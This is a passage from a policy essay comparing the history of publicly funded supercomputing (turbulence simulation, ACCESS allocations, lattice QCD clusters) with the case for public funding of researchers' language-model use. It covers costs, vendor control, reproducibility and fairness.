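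Also in 2015, P. K. Yeung, Xiaomeng Zhai and Katepalli Sreenivasan simulated turbulence far from any wall. Their grid had 8,192 points in each direction, about 550 billion in all, and they ran the simulation on Blue Waters, an NSF-funded supercomputer at Illinois. They were looking for rare events in which the fluid at some spot spins or loses energy tens of thousands of times as intensely as average. Researchers already knew that moderately intense spinning forms long, thin tubes. The most extreme events looked chunkier and didn't last long. It would have been hard to show this by experiment, which would have required mapping the whole three-dimensional flow at the scale of the smallest eddies, just as an extreme event occurred.

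In 2018 Yeung, Sreenivasan and Stephen Pope reported that finer steps in space and time changed some of the statistics for the most violent of these extreme events, so they needed even more computing to know which of their findings to trust. Yeung's group has since run a simulation with 32,768 grid points in each direction on Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. It had 35 trillion points in total, almost 9 million times as many as Kim, Moin and Moser used. The 2025 paper on this simulation is mostly about getting the program to run at that size.

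Of the machines that produced these results, NASA owned the first, the Department of Energy owned Mira and Frontier, and NSF owned only Blue Waters. The results are therefore good evidence for public supercomputing in general but weaker evidence for NSF's centres in particular, although fluid dynamicists used those heavily too. Of the 50 largest projects at the NSF centres in early fiscal 1995, five had "turbulence" or "turbulent" in the title, and one of these, on turbulent convection in rotating fluids, was the second largest.

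### How ACCESS shares out time

A researcher who wants time on a national supercomputer today usually applies to ACCESS, which offers four sizes of award. ACCESS's *Project Types* sets out the terms.

| Tier | Maximum award | What to send | When to apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explore | 400,000 credits | A short overview | Any time |
| Discover | 1,500,000 credits | One-page proposal | Any time |
| Accelerate | 3,000,000 credits | Proposal of up to three pages | Any time |
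| Maximize | Set in hours or other units of a particular machine | Proposal of up to ten pages | Every six months |

Researchers first win credits and then exchange them for time on a particular computer. Each computer's operator sets its own exchange rate and has to approve the project, as ACCESS's *Use credits* explains. An Explore award requires only a short overview and a CV, yet at one credit per processor core per hour, it would keep a 45-core machine busy for a year.

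For small requests, staff check only that the applicant is eligible and that the machine suits the job. Awards below 3 million credits don't have to go through the allocations committee, according to the documentation for Jetstream2, one of the computers in the system. Researchers can't get more than 3 million credits in total under one research grant, so a project that needs more has to make a Maximize request. Credit awards last 12 months or as long as the grant behind the project. Maximize awards last 12 months, so the largest users have to apply every year.

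According to the University of Michigan's *Getting Started with the NSF ACCESS Program*, work in any field and with any source of funding can qualify for ACCESS, and graduate students can apply. ACCESS accepts machine learning projects as well as traditional simulation, so a chemist who wants to run an open-weight model can already apply, provided they can set it up on someone else's machine.

The system seems less crowded than it was. In 1995, researchers requested at least twice as much time at the NSF centres as was available. In the round that closed in September 2024, ACCESS gave 90 Maximize projects nearly 1.6 billion hours on ordinary processors and over 4 million hours on GPUs, the chips used for most AI work. The average award was 90% of the request, and ACCESS (2025) said it had room to award more.

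These figures don't prove that every researcher has enough computing time. Researchers know roughly what they can get and ask accordingly, and some never write the ten-page application. An average across all machines can also hide a queue for the newest GPUs, for which demand has grown since 2024. But the figures make it hard to argue that American scientists face a general famine of computing like the one Smarr described. *Retrospective on the Lax Report*, a recent review of what became of the panel's recommendations, also finds that access has broadened. The gaps it identifies are in trained people, maintenance of scientific software and hardware designed for science.

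### What NSF spends on shared computing

NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure, which funds ACCESS and most of the computers in it, had $249 million in fiscal 2025, a little under 3% of NSF's budget of about $9 billion. After inflation, the office's budget was about twice what Congress provided for the first supercomputing programme in 1985.

The office's $249 million pays for networks, research software, data services, cybersecurity and training as well as computer time. It doesn't include everything NSF spends on computing. The largest omission is the Leadership-Class Computing Facility in Texas, a construction project of about $457 million, which the National Science Foundation's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) lists under a separate account for major equipment. The figure also leaves out the atmospheric scientists' supercomputers, which NSF's geosciences directorate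 supports, and any computers or cloud services that researchers buy with their own grants.

Spending outside NSF is also missing. Universities run their own clusters and pay much of the staff, and the Department of Energy has a separate budget for machines such as Frontier. The future of NSF's own share is uncertain. For fiscal 2027 the administration requested $3.96 billion in discretionary money for the whole agency, less than half of what it had in 2025. A new programme to pay for researchers' AI use might therefore have to compete for money with the supercomputers as well as with grants.

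## How lattice QCD obtained its own publicly funded machines

Fluid dynamicists mostly share supercomputers with other fields. American lattice QCD physicists do too, but since the early 2000s the Department of Energy has also paid for computers dedicated to their field. These have been cheap by supercomputing standards, at roughly $2 million to $4 million a year for the whole field.

### What the calculation does

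Protons and neutrons consist of quarks held together by the strong nuclear force. Physicists have had the theory of this force, quantum chromodynamics (QCD), since the 1970s. At very high energies the force is weak enough for physicists to calculate its effects with pen and paper. Inside a proton it is too strong for that, so for decades nobody could work out the proton's mass from the theory.

Lattice QCD replaces continuous space and time with a grid of points. Quarks sit on the points, and the gluon field, which carries the strong force, sits on the links between neighbouring points. Physicists call one complete set of values for the gluon field a configuration. Each quantity they want to calculate is a weighted average over all possible configurations. There are too many to go through, so the program takes a random sample that favours those with the most weight. It makes each configuration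 by altering the previous one, and physicists save only those far enough apart in the sequence to be nearly independent.

They then calculate how quarks travel through each saved configuration. To find the proton's mass, for example, they start three quarks together and measure how quickly the signal fades with time, because a heavier particle's signal fades faster. The average over the sample has a statistical error, as in an opinion poll, and using four times as many configurations halves that error.

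The grid adds its own errors because it represents continuous space as separate points in a finite box. *tmLQCD* (2009), which describes a widely used program, gives the example of a box 3 femtometres wide with points 0.1 femtometres apart. A proton is about 1.7 femtometres across, so it fits with little room to spare. This grid has 30 points along each side, or 30⁴ = 810,000 in total if it extends equally far in time. Physicists repeat the calculation with finer spacings and larger boxes, then extrapolate to zero spacing and infinite size. With many current methods, the error from the spacing is roughly proportional to the square of the spacing, so halving the spacing cuts that error to about a quarter.

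### Why it is expensive, and how it became cheaper

Halving the grid spacing in the same box doubles the number of points in each of four directions, giving 2⁴ = 16 times as many. The work grows by more than a factor of 16, for three reasons listed in *Recent Progress in Lattice QCD* (Onogi, 2009). The program repeatedly solves a very large set of linear equations for the quarks, and each solution takes more iterations on a finer grid. It also has to change the field in smaller steps, and it needs more steps to reach a configuration that is independent of the last.

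At the field's 2001 conference in Berlin, the Japanese physicist Akira Ukawa presented a formula for the total cost, fitted to the experience of two Japanese groups. *Lattice QCD – from quark confinement to asymptotic freedom*, a review from the following year, gives the cost of one configuration in this form:

3.3 × (140 MeV / m)⁶ × (L / 3 fm)⁵ × (0.1 fm / a)⁷ teraflops-years

Here a is the spacing, L is the width of the box and m is the mass of the pion, the lightest particle made of quarks. A teraflops-year is the work a computer does in a year at a steady trillion arithmetic operations per second. The pion's real mass is about 140 MeV, but physicists gave it a larger mass in the program, by making the quarks heavier, because this saved a lot of computing.

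- Halving the spacing multiplies the cost by 2⁷ = 128.
- Doubling the width of the box multiplies it by 2⁵ = 32.
- Halving the pion's mass multiplies it by 2⁶ = 64.

A thousand configurations with the real pion mass, in the 3-femtometre box, would have required 3,300 teraflops-years of computing. With a pion of 300 MeV, more than twice as heavy as the real one, they would have required about 34. Physicists began to call this steep rise the "Berlin wall", according to *SuperB* (2007), the design report for a proposed particle collider.

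Better algorithms overcame this barrier within a few years. The new programs prepare the linear equations so that they take fewer iterations to solve, for instance by dividing the grid into blocks. They also recalculate the most computationally demanding part of the force on the field less often than the rest. Giusti (2006), in *Light dynamical fermions on the lattice*, compared one of these algorithms with Ukawa's formula. The amount of computation now rose with the sixth power of the inverse spacing instead of the seventh, and with the first power of the inverse quark mass instead of the third. (Ukawa's formula used the sixth power of the inverse pion mass, which is equivalent because the quark mass is proportional to the square of the pion mass.) The constant factor was also about 100 times smaller.

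In actual runs, the reduction in computing depended on the quark mass. *2+1 Flavor Lattice QCD toward the Physical Point* (2008), by a Japanese group, reported a reduction of 20 to 30 times and concluded that calculations with the real quark masses were feasible on existing computers of about 10 teraflops. *Lattice QCD: a critical status report* (2008) judged that boxes wider than 4 femtometres, or lattice spacings under 0.05 femtometres, were still out of reach.

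### Physicists build their own computers

Around 1990, American lattice physicists had far too little computing power, and commercial supercomputers were expensive. *USQCD* (Edwards 2025), a history by a former spokesman of the American collaboration, describes how a group met at a restaurant during a conference in Tallahassee and started a project to get a teraflops machine. They proposed designs based first on a Thinking Machines supercomputer, then on a modified version of it, and then on an early DEC chip, but none of the proposals succeeded.

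So the physicists built their own computer. Their calculation suits a simple machine because each point on the grid needs data mainly from its neighbours, and thousands of cheap processors can each take a small block and exchange only the data at the edges. A small team, mostly physicists, spent five years designing and building QCDSP, which used 20,480 digital signal processors, chips made for jobs such as handling sound. *The 1 Teraflops QCDSP computer* puts the cost of parts at about $4 million, including research and development, and salaries at another $1.5 million. The Department of Energy paid for the two fifths of the machine at Columbia University, and a Japanese-American research centre at Brookhaven National Laboratory paid for the rest. QCDSP won the Gordon Bell prize for cost performance in 1998.

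Physicists compared such machines by the price of one megaflop/s, a million operations per second, at the speed the machine sustained on their own programs. Three machines dominated the field in 2000, according to *Lattice Field Theory*. One, running since 1996, had cost about $70 per megaflop/s, QCDSP about $10, and the third $5. But the two QCDSP installations together sustained only 0.3 teraflops. By Ukawa's formula, they would have needed 11,000 years to produce the thousand configurations with the pion at its real mass, and more than a century with it at 300 MeV.

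The next generation of machines aimed for $1 per sustained megaflop/s. European physicists were developing apeNEXT, part of their APE series of purpose-built computers. Columbia, British lattice physicists, the centre at Brookhaven and IBM developed QCDOC, which put a processor and its communication links on one chip. *Performance of machines for lattice QCD simulations* puts QCDOC's price at about $1.10 per sustained megaflop/s and says power and cooling added less than 2% of the purchase price per year.

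By then ordinary PC parts had caught up. *Recent development and perspectives of machines for lattice QCD* described a cluster of 512 standard processors that would cost less than $1 per megaflops. Holmgren (2005) reported in *U.S. Lattice Clusters and the USQCD Project* that an American cluster achieved slightly less than $1 per megaflops that year on one of the field's main programs. A special chip takes years to design, so there was much less reason to make one once a cluster could match its price for the same performance.

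### What the Department of Energy paid, and what it bought

USQCD, the collaboration behind these clusters, includes almost all lattice QCD physicists in the United States. It had about 145 members in 2012 and 192 in 2025. *Computational Resources for Lattice Gauge Theory* (2002), its early strategic plan, asked for about $9.4 million a year from fiscal 2006 onwards.

The Department of Energy's *Exhibit 300* (2008), a business case that agencies write for the White House budget office, lists $2.5 million a year for lattice QCD computing for fiscal 2006 to 2008 and $1.7 million for 2009. The four-year total of $9.2 million was a little less than the physicists had wanted for one year. The next project had $18.15 million for fiscal 2010 to 2014, rising from $3 million in the first year to $4.2 million in the last, and later lost $100,000 to a budget cut. A separate stimulus project added almost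 $5 million of hardware and operations. By the early 2020s the department was spending $3.5 million a year through two programmes, according to Edwards's *USQCD Long Range Computing Plan* (2023).

These budgets covered staff as well as hardware. *LQCD-ext Project Management* (Boroski, 2012) breaks down the $18.15 million into $10.4 million for equipment, $6.9 million for staff, and small amounts for travel, spare parts and a reserve. A separate Department of Energy programme paid for writing the physics software, at about $1.8 million in 2011–12. About 102 people ran jobs on the project's machines in fiscal 2011, when the budget was $3.25 million, or around $32,000 per user.

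The collaboration kept unusually good records of what it got for the money. *LQCD-ext Technical Performance and Remaining Plans for FY10/FY11 Deployments* (Holmgren 2011) lists the price and measured speed of each cluster at Fermilab and Jefferson Lab.

| Cluster | In use from | Price per computer | Sustained megaflop/s per computer | Price per megaflop/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pion (first half) | before 2006 | $1,910 | 1,660 | $1.15 |
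| 6n | March 2006 | $1,785 | 2,430 | $0.74 |
| Kaon | October 2006 | $2,617 | 4,260 | $0.61 |
| 7n | June 2007 | $3,320 | 7,550 | $0.44 |
| J/Psi (first half) | January 2009 | $2,274 | 9,810 | $0.23 |
| Ds | December 2010 | $5,810 | 50,810 | $0.114 |

Before Ds, the price had been halving every 1.6 years. At that rate, the new algorithms' 20- to 30-fold saving equalled seven or eight years of falling hardware prices.

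Engineers measured the speeds by running two versions of the program that solves the quark equations, each on 128 processor cores, and averaging the results. Peak speed, which manufacturers usually advertise, would have been a poor guide to performance on lattice QCD. J/Psi and Ds had nearly the same peak, 57.5 and 61.4 teraflops, but J/Psi sustained 8.4 teraflops on lattice QCD and Ds sustained 12.5. Ds also cost less, at $1.43 million against $1.89 million.

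To buy the Ds machine, the project asked manufacturers for information in February 2010, invited bids in April and placed the order at the end of June. It judged the bids by price, speed on lattice QCD programs, use of power and space, and the company's record. Before each purchase, the project gathered figures on the sizes of members' past jobs, presented its plan to outside reviewers and wrote a comparison of the alternatives, which the collaboration's executive committee examined.

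This worked less well when the technology changed. Graphics chips (GPUs) ran some lattice QCD research projects two to ten times as fast, but others couldn't use them because nobody had written the software. The standard speed test didn't predict how much a given research project would gain, so the computing project tracked the cost of real jobs on both kinds of hardware and bought a mixture. Federal budget politics also delayed purchases. In fiscal 2011 Congress passed seven temporary funding measures before agreeing on a full-year budget. Fermilab could at first afford only half of that year's planned extension to Ds, and the GPU cluster came several months late.

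### How members divide the time

USQCD doesn't give each member an equal share. Mackenzie (2012), in *Overview and USQCD Collaboration Management*, describes a yearly competition with three classes of proposal:

- Type A is for large projects that produce data for everyone's use, or results on the collaboration's list of goals.
- Type B projects don't have to do either, and together get 10% to 15% of the time.
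- Type C is for small tests, such as trying out a new program.

A committee of lattice physicists reviews the proposals, and the applicants then discuss their plans at a meeting of the whole collaboration. For 2012–13, applicants requested about 490 million core-hours of cluster time, nearly twice what the clusters then supplied in a year. Disk and tape storage also count against an allocation, and a user who returns a tape gets back part of what was deducted for it.

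The field is so small that its researchers have to judge each other's requests. In the 2012 round, at least two of the seven committee members had requests of their own. In Boroski's survey of users for fiscal 2011, some complained that nobody could tell why some proposals did better than others, and the committee started sending each applicant a short explanation. Overall satisfaction with the machines was 87%, below the target of 92%.

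Members used 97% of the time available on one Fermilab cluster in March 2024, according to USQCD (2024). The system is still running, and Fermilab lists 18 Type A projects and 10 smaller ones for 2026–27. One of the smaller projects is testing AI agents that fetch data and write scripts.

USQCD's members also compete for time on the largest national machines, where they generate many of their configurations. When a new supercomputer opened at Argonne National Laboratory, USQCD was the only project with a multi-year programme ready to run. The separate money for software allowed it to use about a third of the machine's time in 2008 and finish three years of planned configurations in one year.

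### What the calculations found

A simple test of lattice QCD is whether it gives the right masses for particles that physicists have already measured. *Ab-initio Determination of Light Hadron Masses*, published in 2008 by the Budapest-Marseille-Wuppertal collaboration (BMW), used the measured masses of three particles to fix the quark masses and the overall scale, then calculated the masses of other light particles. For the nucleon (the proton or neutron) it got 936 MeV, with a statistical error of 25 MeV and a systematic error of 22 MeV. The measured value is 939 MeV. The other calculated masses also agreed with measurement within errors of a few per cent. Because nearly all of the proton's mass comes from the energy of the quarks and gluons inside it, these results were strong evidence that the theory accounts for that energy correctly.

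Physicists already knew the proton's mass from measurements. The muon provided a harder test of lattice QCD, because they did not agree on the answer in advance. The muon is a heavier relative of the electron and acts as a tiny magnet. Its strength, g, is slightly more than 2, and physicists quote the excess as a = (g − 2)/2. Every kind of particle that interacts with the muon changes the value of a very slightly, so a gap between the measured and predicted values could be a sign of undiscovered particles.

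For about twenty years there was such a gap. The hardest part of the prediction is the effect of quarks that briefly appear and vanish around the muon, known as hadronic vacuum polarisation. Theorists used to work it out from measurements of what comes out when electrons and positrons collide. Lattice physicists calculate it directly from QCD. The two methods gave different answers, 6,931 ± 40 from the collision data in 2020 and 7,132 ± 61 from the lattice in 2025, in units of 10⁻¹¹, according to *Precision Muon Physics* (2026). The difference is less than 3%, but it closes most of the gap:

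| | Value of a, in units of 10⁻¹¹ | Uncertainty | Distance from measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured world average, 2025 | 116,592,071.5 | 14.5 | |
| Prediction in 2020, from collision data | 116,591,810 | 43 | 261.5 |
| Prediction in 2025, from lattice QCD | 116,592,033 | 62 | 38.5 |

The measured average includes the final result of Fermilab's muon experiment, which came out in June 2025 with a precision of 127 parts per billion. The 2025 prediction comes from *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon in the Standard Model* (2025), a review in which an international group of theorists switched from collision data to lattice calculations. The gap between prediction and measurement was more than five times the combined uncertainty before the switch and is now smaller than the uncertainty.

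The BMW collaboration had reached this conclusion first, when most theorists still trusted the collision data. BMW and a partner group have since calculated the quark contribution to a precision of 0.45%, as Stokes, Cotellucci and colleagues (2026) report in *BMW/DMZ calculation of the hadronic vacuum polarisation for the muon magnetic moment*. In *Higher-order hadronic vacuum polarization contribution to the muon g-2 from lattice QCD*, Beltran, Conigli and colleagues (2026) calculated a smaller related term and found it 4.6 standard deviations from the estimates based on collision data, unless those estimates include the recent CMD-3 experiment. It is still not known why the older collision experiments gave different results.

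Both results are better evidence for lattice QCD than for USQCD's clusters. BMW is mainly European. American groups contributed to the 2025 average, but it would be hard to say how much of it came from machines the Department of Energy bought for the field.

### Why the case persuaded the department

Lattice physicists could give a fairly exact answer to Kenneth Wilson's question about why anyone should pay for ten times as much computing. Ten times the computing, spent on more configurations of the same kind, cuts the statistical error to about a third. They could also estimate how much computing a finer grid or a larger box would need before anyone bought a machine. The physicists planning the SuperB collider did this in 2007 to predict how accurate lattice calculations would be by the time it had data. They estimated the computing needed for grids with a spacing of 0.033 femtometres in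 a box 4.5 femtometres wide. They couldn't allow for better algorithms, so they probably underestimated what a given computer would achieve.

More computing could help make the prediction of the muon's magnetic moment more precise. The prediction's uncertainty is about four times the measurement's, so better experiments won't help much until the prediction improves. If the uncertainty were entirely statistical, matching the experiment's precision would take about 18 times as many configurations. Because it isn't, some of the improvement will have to come from finer grids and better methods, but theorists know which uncertainty they need to reduce and by how much.

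Officials could also check whether the physicists had done what they promised. One of the Department of Energy's targets for 2007 was to complete two half-finished sets of configurations on a grid of 48³ × 144 points. Progress in most research is harder to measure.

Generating configurations takes a great deal of computing, but different groups of physicists can then use the same set to study many different particles. Onogi describes how at least two other teams, HPQCD and a joint Fermilab–MILC group, used the MILC collaboration's configurations in separate calculations of how particles containing a charm quark decay. HPQCD got errors of only 1% to 2%. The department's business case included archives and catalogues for sharing such data, so the department was paying partly for a shared resource.

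The department also funded the machines because it already spent far more on particle accelerators, and physicists often can't interpret an accelerator's measurements without a number from lattice QCD. Mackenzie writes that this led the department to ask lattice physicists to organise themselves. USQCD (2021) reminded applicants that their projects should serve the department's experiments, "to ensure continued funding for USQCD-owned computational resources". A field whose calculations weren't needed for an expensive experiment would have had a weaker claim to funding, however good those calculations were.

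None of this proves that $3 million a year of lattice QCD was better value than $3 million of other physics. The department has also invested some $2 billion in large shared machines. Mackenzie argued that the field still needs its own because about half of the work consists of small and medium jobs, which the largest machines aren't meant for, and every big new set of configurations creates more of them. The field's own clusters supplied between a third and half of its total computing until new national machines came into use around 2023, and the clusters' share has fallen since. In 2025 Edwards asked whether universities, and even the national laboratories, would be renting their computing from cloud companies by 2030.

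## Testing whether the supercomputing precedent applies to language models

Fluid dynamicists and lattice physicists got public computing because their calculations were worth doing and no single research group could pay for them. Someone who wants funders to pay for language models can argue from that record:

1. Public funders are right to pay for computing when good research needs it and a single group can't afford it.
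2. Some good research now needs language models, and needs more of them than a single group can afford.
3. Language models don't differ from supercomputers in any way that removes the reasons for paying.
4. So public funders should pay for the language models that this research needs.

Few people have argued in full that the supercomputing precedent applies to language models. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) treats AI as research infrastructure and compares its arrival with that of statistics and simulation. Lawfare groups NAIRR with ACCESS and INCITE, a Department of Energy programme that gives researchers time on machines such as Frontier, and criticises nearly all such programmes as too small for large universities. Government agencies have already acted on the comparison to some extent. According to NSF, the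 Department of Energy offered the NAIRR pilot time on its Summit supercomputer. But Lawfare and NSF are discussing AI computing in general, much of it for people who build models, so applying the comparison to a chemist's token bill takes a further step.

The supercomputing record supports the first premise fairly well, although it can't show that the money would have done less good elsewhere. The other two premises need more support.

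### Whether a research group can afford it

Paying for a language-model subscription doesn't need the supercomputing precedent to justify it. At $200 a month, a subscription costs $2,400 a year, which a lab can pay from a grant, as it pays for statistics software. Alternatively, the university can buy access for everyone, as its library buys journals.

Agents can cost much more. According to IMD, a business school, 5,000 engineers at Uber adopted a coding agent that cost $500 to $2,000 per user per month, or $6,000 to $24,000 a year. This is about what funders used to spend per supercomputer user. NSF funding for its four centres in 1995 was $70.9 million, or $9,000 to $10,000 per user, and the lattice QCD project spent about $32,000 per user in 2011. Neither figure is adjusted for inflation.

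The costs were also spread as unevenly as token costs probably are. In the mid-1990s, 4% of the centres' users did 64% of the computing. If NSF's budget is split in those proportions, the heavy users cost roughly $150,000 each and the others about $3,500 each, or one and a half times the price of a year's subscription. So, as with supercomputing, the second premise is plausible for a minority of researchers and false for most.

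One difference is that a supercomputer is a single enormous purchase, while a lab can buy five dollars' worth of tokens. This matters less than it might seem, since academics in 1982 could already rent supercomputer time by the hour. Few did, because it would have left them less money for students. A lab with a large token bill faces the same trade-off, but so does a lab that buys mice or DNA sequencing, and funders pay for those through ordinary grants. High cost is a reason to fund heavy users, but it doesn't show that they need a special programme.

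The comparison with software also has a weakness. Leicht points out that another user costs a software company very little, whereas every extra thousand tokens takes scarce computing power. A company can sell unlimited use of a statistics package without losing money, but it may lose money on a generous AI subscription. Morales's estimate that $200 can buy $14,000 worth of tokens suggests that AI looks as cheap as software partly because of how companies currently price it.

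Fields also differ in what they can afford. Mathematics grants mostly pay for people to meet, and Scientific American's *Math Is Quietly in Crisis over NSF Funding Cuts* reports a 72% cut in federal funding for the subject. A genomics lab could easily cover $200 a month for AI use, but a mathematician with no grant would have to pay it out of their own salary.

### Whether applicants can predict what they need

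People who apply for supercomputer time can usually say how much they need. The Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC) gives out small startup allocations so that researchers can test and time their programs first. Teams that want its largest awards, of up to 5 million node-hours on a machine called Frontera, must show that they are ready to use them. (A node is one of the many computers that make up the machine.)

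Some work with language models is just as predictable. A lab that wants a model to read 40,000 papers can run it on 400 of them and multiply the bill by 100.

The search for a proof is different. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, the search will take ten attempts on average, but about one search in ten will still have found nothing after 22. In practice the researcher doesn't know whether the chance is 10%, 1% or zero, because the problem may be beyond the model.

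Kenneth Wilson asked why anyone should pay for ten times as much computing. Lattice physicists could answer because they knew how much it would reduce their errors. The benefit is much less certain when a language model attempts a proof. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, going from 10 attempts to 100 raises the overall chance from about 10% to 63%, but if the model can't solve the problem, the extra 90 attempts don't help.

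Published costs give applicants little help when they leave out failed attempts, as OpenAI's figure for its ten solutions does. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, prefers First Proof, a test in which experts set the conditions and refereed the answers. The models solved seven of its ten problems to a publishable standard, at a computing cost of $10 to $1,000 each. The published results include the failures as well as the successes. A few more tests of this kind in other fields would give funders figures to compare with an applicant's budget.

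Companies also have trouble budgeting for AI. Fortune (2026) reports that Uber spent its annual AI budget in four months and then capped spending at $1,500 per employee per month. Token prices are also uncertain over the life of a grant. Evans, in *Ways to think about token pricing*, compares forecasting them to making a five-year forecast of the broadband market in 1998. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that new models weren't causing lasting rises in the price of AI computing, which is reassuring but is weak evidence about prices in 2029.

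Unpredictable need is a good reason to start with small awards, but not to refuse funding altogether. Funders often pay for work that may find nothing, such as a fossil hunt, and they handle that uncertainty by fixing the sum in advance. Uber did much the same with its cap.

### Who gets the money and what the public keeps

Public supercomputing also made money for companies. NSF's centres bought machines from commercial manufacturers, and the lattice physicists' clusters used commercial processors. But the centres kept the machines they bought, and their users controlled their own programs. Users could read the code and later move it to another manufacturer's computer. Suppliers still posed a risk, as the Princeton centre found when ETA failed, but they couldn't change the equations in a user's program.

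A lab that buys API access owns neither the machine nor the model. The company decides which version to run, what to charge, which questions the model will refuse and how much each customer can use. Collas stresses that a company can withdraw access without breaching any agreement. In March 2023, for example, OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would shut off Codex, a code-writing model that about a hundred academic papers had used. After complaints, it kept the model available to researchers through its access programme. More recently, Anthropic stopped covering an outside agent tool, according to Tangermann, and West Virginia University reported rationed access to Claude.

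Customers have mostly accepted this. In an earlier Brookings article, Wheeler cites research from MIT and Georgia Tech finding that closed models get about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue, even though open models are often cheaper and increasingly comparable. Wheeler blames the ways companies lock in the developers who build on their models.

The National Research Platform, an NSF-supported network of computers at many sites, runs open-weight models and accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's API. A lab can often switch its program to the platform by changing little more than the address, access key and model name. Checking that the new model gives good enough answers on the lab's own data takes longer.

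AI companies also compete with their customers, which Cray mostly didn't do. They sell a research tool and publish research in the same fields. In *AI and Mathematics* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the Oxford mathematician András Juhász discusses the anger when OpenAI took up the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, after hearing rumours that Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster were making progress on it. OpenAI denies that its model had picked up their ideas from training data, and Juhász says that mathematicians were scooping each other long before AI. Still, researchers have reason to hesitate before typing unpublished ideas into a competitor's product.

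These problems mostly disappear when a public centre runs an open-weight model. The centre keeps a copy of the model, which the developer can't change or withdraw. Some of the money still goes to a hardware company, now Nvidia rather than Cray. The National Research Platform is free, within fair-use limits, to researchers at universities that belong to a shared login system called InCommon, according to UW–Madison's *National Research Platform (NRP)*. Argonne National Laboratory runs a similar service on its own machines, with models that include Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, according to Lab Manager's *Argonne National Laboratory Launches Large-Scale AI Inference Service for Open Science*.

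### Repeating the work and checking the result

A physicist who doubts a lattice QCD result can ask for the program and the saved configurations and run the calculation again. Nobody can rerun work done with a proprietary model after the company has retired it. Chesterman and Loy warn that universities are finding it harder to examine, reproduce or challenge the systems their research depends on.

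How much this matters depends on what the model did. If it wrote the program that analysed the data, the lab can publish the program, and anyone can run it without the model. If the model did the analysis itself, for example by sorting 40,000 interview transcripts into categories, the result may depend on the version used. The lab can reduce the problem by having people sort a sample of the transcripts and publishing the model's error rate. It can also use an open-weight model and archive it with the data.

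Mathematicians have the best answer to the worry about reproducibility. Collas argues that anyone can check a proof without needing an API key, a large computer or permission from whoever produced it. Checking is quickest when the proof is written for a proof checker such as Lean. Someone states the theorem in Lean's formal language, the model writes a proof, and a small program called the kernel tests whether each step follows from the ones before. A proof from Claude has to pass the same test as a proof from a student, and it remains valid after Anthropic retires the model version that wrote it.

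However, the kernel can't check whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. For example, Lean's library defines 1/0 as 0 because every function has to return a value. Collas describes a project whose members discovered halfway through that such conventions had changed the meaning of their theorem, even though every proof was still valid. He therefore wants to know who wrote the formal statement and whether they finalized it before the model started work.

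Other sciences have no check as good. Software tests provide a partial check, because they can show that a program gives the right output on known cases. An experimental result needs replication, which costs money and, as Collas notes, doesn't get faster when machines produce more claims. So a funder can worry much less about proprietary models in mathematics than in, say, sociology.

### Models that no grant can buy

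No American university had a CDC 7600 in the early 1970s, but the machine was for sale, so money could fix the shortage.

Money can't fix the equivalent shortage now. On 20 July 2026 Alpöge, a mathematician who works at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim that certain polynomial maps always have polynomial inverses. Scholarly Futures' *Frontier models, transparency and trust; a new golden age in research…for some?* points out that Alpöge's job gives him access to the most advanced models Anthropic has developed. A professor with a large grant can't buy that access because it isn't on sale.

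This rules out one version of the argument from precedent, in which public money puts academics on equal terms with the companies' own staff. Chesterman and Loy think universities can't compete at the technological frontier and should concentrate on judging and preserving knowledge. Their advice is sensible for anyone planning to build a rival to Claude, but it is a less convincing reason for a biologist not to use a model that is already on sale.

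Supercomputing didn't depend on having the world's best machine, and a job that a released model can do is still worth doing when a better model exists. IMD describes AI as becoming cheap "with a lag", with last year's abilities heading towards free while this year's stay expensive. Most science can tolerate the lag. It hurts researchers racing for a famous result, because a company may already have solved the problem with a model they can't use. Funders should be wary of paying for tokens for that kind of work.

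### Fairness, ownership and subsidy

Many people support or oppose public money for AI on grounds that have little to do with supercomputers.

Wheeler and Frazier worry about a divide between people with plenty of tokens and people without. Frazier (2026), in *To Avoid a 'Tokenocracy,' Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems*, wants Congress to guarantee every American a monthly allowance of tokens. The Treasury would buy them in bulk, and people could spend them on any certified company's model. The money would come from a charge on the largest AI companies' revenue or from the fund that supports broadband access. Frazier imagines a café owner in Texas whose landlord, insurer and main competitor all use good AI against her, while her free chatbot stops responding after five exchanges.

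Wheeler is right that cheaper tokens alone won't remove the disadvantage of having less money. Prices are falling fast, so people without much money may soon have what the rich have today. Scientists have an even easier time, since companies give many of them free access. But the rich will have something better by then, so people with less money will still be behind every year.

A bigger difficulty for science funders is that Frazier wants a basic allowance for everybody, while supercomputing centres gave a great deal to a few people with demanding projects. If NSF gave every scientist the same allowance, most would get more than they used and the heavy users would still run out. Concern about fairness is a better reason to help researchers at poorer universities, or in fields that the free offers leave out, than to give everyone the same allowance.

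Gualtieri (2026), in *Mathematics and the LLM*, is more worried about who owns the technology. He is a mathematician at the University of Toronto and is enthusiastic about language models, which he thinks could let mathematicians converse with their entire literature. But he accuses the leading American companies of trying to privatise scientific inquiry. He wants open-source models with open training data, and he doesn't want computing power concentrated in private hands. Open-weight models often fall short of this because their developers release the parameters but not the training data.

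The main obstacle is money. Collas cites an estimate of $200 million to $500 million to develop each version of a leading model, which lasts about six months. NSF's whole office for shared computing had $249 million in 2025. A public agency could run other people's open-weight models on that budget, but it couldn't keep building its own frontier models. If funders refused to pay for anything proprietary until a public rival existed, scientists would go without the strongest tools for years. Still, Gualtieri's position is close to what supercomputing centres did, and it is a strong argument for preferring open-weight models wherever they are good enough.

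Others don't want science agencies to pay AI companies at all. The newsletter post *On overloading notation (and underfunding basic science)* objects to the "capture" of NSF by companies whose conduct, such as acquiring a huge library of pirated books, would get an academic fired. It adds that basic science is already short of money and that other federal agencies are better suited to working with industry. Academe Blog's *From the Editor* (2026) describes university workers organising against the AI industry's role on campus. In the same issue of Academe, the magazine of the American Association of University Professors (AAUP), Daniel Greene complains that academics have little say in what AI their universities buy, though he calls help with research the "best use case" for AI.

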